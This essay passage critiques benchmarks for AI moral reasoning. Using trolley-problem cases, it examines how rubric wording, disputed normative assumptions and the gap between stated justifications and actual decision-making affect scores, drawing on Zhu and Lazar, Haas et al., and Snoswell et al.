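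A test that grades reasoning still needs a view about which considerations are relevant. Suppose a rubric for Footbridge gives credit for mentioning the man's rights, the difference between using someone and harming him as a side effect, and the number of lives at stake. An act utilitarian might answer that five deaths are worse than one, that rights matter only through their effects on well-being, and that these effects are the same in both options. If act utilitarianism is true, this answer contains everything that matters, but it would lose marks for leaving out considerations that the theory gives no weight of their own. The rubric would favour someone who believes that several kinds of consideration matter independently, which is a disputed position in normative ethics.

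The item on harmful or illegal advice has similar effects. Pushing a stranger off a bridge is illegal almost everywhere, so an argument for pushing could lose marks for its conclusion even in a test meant to ignore conclusions. Testers may have good reasons to discourage chatbots from recommending crimes, but those reasons do not come from a neutral standard of good reasoning.

In a separate set of 150 examples, models must reason within a named theory, such as Bentham's utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. This avoids the problem because the theory determines what is relevant. But a good score shows only that a model can apply the theory it was given, which is again verification.

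The scores also depend heavily on how the experts phrased their rubrics. Zhu and Lazar asked language models to write rubrics, as the experts had. On a sample of 100 scenarios, rubrics by three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the human rubrics contained. The same models had scored between 68.2 and 71.9 per cent when they discussed the scenarios. Rubrics by four much smaller models covered between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent, while their discussions had scored below 60 per cent. The models could evidently produce many considerations that they left out when they answered freely.

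Zhu and Lazar then looked for considerations that appeared in only one of the two kinds of rubric. Across 11 models and 100 scenarios, they counted 5,748 that appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in the human ones. They had chosen scenarios in which the human rubrics were likely to have the most unique content, which gave the humans an advantage in the comparison. However, many of the models' additions were about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to its conclusion or separating facts from assumptions. The human rubrics had slightly more unique items about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may not count as moral considerations at all.

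The experts' instructions required each item to be something that most good answers would include. Zhu and Lazar used language models to check 11,450 items against this requirement, and the models classified 5,043 (44 per cent) as failing it. After the same models rewrote those items in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The rise is less impressive than it looks, because a more general item is usually easier to satisfy. For example, more essays will mention a war than a particular siege in it. GPT-5.4 proposed the changes and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models whose scores rose. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the revised test, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either small models reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones, or the revised test no longer distinguishes good reasoning from adequate reasoning. Still,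 Zhu and Lazar show convincingly that the original scores did not measure moral reasoning alone, since they depended so much on the wording.

A model may also write a good argument that has nothing to do with how it reached its decision. According to Zhu and Lazar's summary, Julia Haas and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Nature* article that current tests show at most moral performance, not moral competence. A student who has memorised a sample essay on the trolley problem performs well but may be lost when the case changes. Snoswell and colleagues found that 33 of the 69 papers they surveyed asked models to justify their verdicts, but that none investigated whether the verdicts actually rested on those justifications.

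Snoswell and colleagues propose to test whether a machine is reasonable, by which they mean that it

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range,
- gives adequate reasons for them,
- treats morally similar situations alike, and
- makes only reasonable mistakes.

They defend this standard on the grounds that it supports social cooperation. People who disagree about ethics can still live and work with someone who is reasonable in this sense, because they can predict what she will do and argue with her about it. A good score would thus certify that a machine is a tolerable partner for people with different moral views. Many buyers would want to know that, and they could learn it without first settling which ethical theory is correct.

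The standard still has normative content. Testers have to decide whether pushing the man is within the acceptable range, and philosophers are so divided that it is hard to exclude either answer. The testers would then accept both and check whether the machine treats similar cases alike. Suppose it turns the trolley in Switch but not in Loop. According to the doctrine of double effect, the two cases differ in the way that matters most, because the plan requires the workman's death only in Loop. In 1985, Thomson thought that the extra track made no moral difference. A tester who agreed with her would mark the machine as inconsistent, while one who accepted double effect would mark it as consistent.
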